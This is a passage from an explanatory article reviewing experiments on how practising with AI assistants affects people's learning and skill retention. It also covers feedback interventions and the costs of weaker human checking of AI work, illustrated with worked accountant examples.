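All three groups got better at the puzzles, so no group seems to have lost skill on average. The group with cheap AI improved by 0.63 objects per minute less than the group without AI, which is an estimate of λ. Cheaper help also doubled the number of requests. But neither difference would be significant at the 5% level in a conventional two-sided test. The difference in final speed is clearer (p = 0.01 for cheap AI against no AI), while accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

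People who asked for help also learned more slowly than those who didn't, placing 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the last phase, compared with 3.86. People decided for themselves whether to ask, so this comparison wasn't randomised, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask. The group that didn't ask also included the 42 people who had no AI to ask.

When people asked for help seems to have mattered more than how often they asked. Wu and colleagues measured the share of time each person spent working alone before first requesting help. People with a larger share improved more, even after accounting for initial ability, while the number of requests was unrelated to improvement. Again, though, people chose when to ask, and the more patient ones may have learned faster anyway.

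When Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle phase to predict performance in the last one, they overestimated the people who had used AI and underestimated those who hadn't. A manager who saw only the middle phase would have made the same mistake. Learners may not notice the loss of skill either. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which school pupils practised mathematics with ChatGPT. The pupils did better during practice but worse in a later exam without it, and did not recognise the decline.

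### Feedback on what people hand over

Maier and colleagues tested whether telling people how they were using AI would help them learn. They had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. One randomly chosen group practised alone. The other four had an AI assistant that gave only general guidance unless someone explicitly asked for more, such as the complete answer.

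Two of those four groups got feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to notice about their understanding in later problems. It did not tell them to ask for less help. Two groups, one of which also got the feedback, earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for a lot of help.

| | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Test questions answered correctly |
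|---|---|---|
| No AI | None possible | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reduced points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of getting a test question right (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Both effects were significant in the researchers' preplanned one-sided tests, but the evidence is only moderate because the intervals reach or cross 1. Reducing the points had no significant effect on either outcome. It made people use the assistant less overall, but requests for general guidance did not fall significantly.

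Feedback raised the average score by about a third of a question. It also led people to ask for complete answers on fewer of the nine problems that counted, by about half a problem on average. That small amount of extra practice probably wouldn't raise scores so much by itself. The feedback may also have made people pay more attention to whether they understood the method, or the gain may be partly luck. The two feedback groups still did only about as well as people who had practised without AI.

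The difference between practising with unrestricted AI and practising alone was small and could easily be due to chance. Only 39% of the AI-only group ever asked for a complete answer, perhaps because they had to request it explicitly. Across all the AI groups, those who asked for more complete answers did much worse on the test, but people who were bad at fractions would have both asked for more answers and scored lower.

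Dislike of mental effort may also have contributed. People who said they enjoyed thinking asked for fewer complete answers, and the odds fell by about half with each extra point on the questionnaire. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the same trait did not predict who used AI. The trait may affect how much of a task people hand over more than whether they use AI. But people who enjoyed thinking also scored higher on the fractions test, so they may have needed less help.

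### When lost practice weakens checking

These studies are relevant to a common worry that people who delegate tasks they dislike will stop practising them, so their skill will decline or never develop. Judging the AI's work takes the same skill, and checking alone isn't enough to maintain it, so people would become worst at catching errors in the tasks they most wanted to delegate.

Randomised experiments offer some support for the idea that people learn less when AI replaces their own effort, at least over an hour or so. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker. Research on pilots offers some support, but accounts of it differ. Budzyń and colleagues cite it as evidence that automation weakens manual flying skills, while Margondai and colleagues say that those skills largely survive and that pilots get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.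 If the second account is right, the skills most at risk are close to those a person needs to supervise AI.

None of these studies directly tested whether people need to be able to do a task to judge AI's work on it. The programming experiment comes closest, because checking code involves reading and debugging it. Ma and colleagues' study of data-science work offers less support for the idea, since experts let the same serious error through about as often as novices did. The need for skill probably varies by task. An accountant can see that two totals don't match without remembering how to reconcile them, but she may need recent practice to notice that a payment is recorded against the wrong supplier.

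It is also unclear whether checking the AI's work maintains a skill. An accountant still gets practice from working through each of the AI's reconciliations line by line, but not from glancing at the total. People have little reason to check carefully when finding an error means redoing a job they dislike.

Even if a skill fades, losing it may not matter. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews of classroom research, covering 79 and 54 studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies in which older adults who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although this may be because healthier people use more technology. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI could be different because it takes over composing ideas as well as storage and calculation.

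Calculators also differ from AI in that they almost never get a sum wrong, so their users rarely need to catch errors. Whether a skill is worth keeping therefore depends on how reliable the tool is. Suppose the AI is 80% reliable at reconciling the accountant's invoices, and she catches three in four of its errors. As in the first section, each error costs $40 if she catches it and redoes the job, and $200 if she misses it. Delegating then gains the firm $14 per reconciliation. If she loses practice and catches only one in four errors, the firm loses $2 instead. But if the AI becomes 95% reliable, the firm gains $22 even with her weaker checking, and her lost skill hardly matters unless she has to work without AI.

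Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue in a letter that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths could give more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

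Such practice might also pay for itself in an office. If reconciling one invoice account in ten by hand were enough to keep the accountant catching three in four errors, the firm would gain $126 on every ten accounts, whereas it would lose $20 if she delegated all ten and got worse at checking. None of these studies measured how much practice is enough, and she is unlikely to volunteer for work she delegated to avoid.
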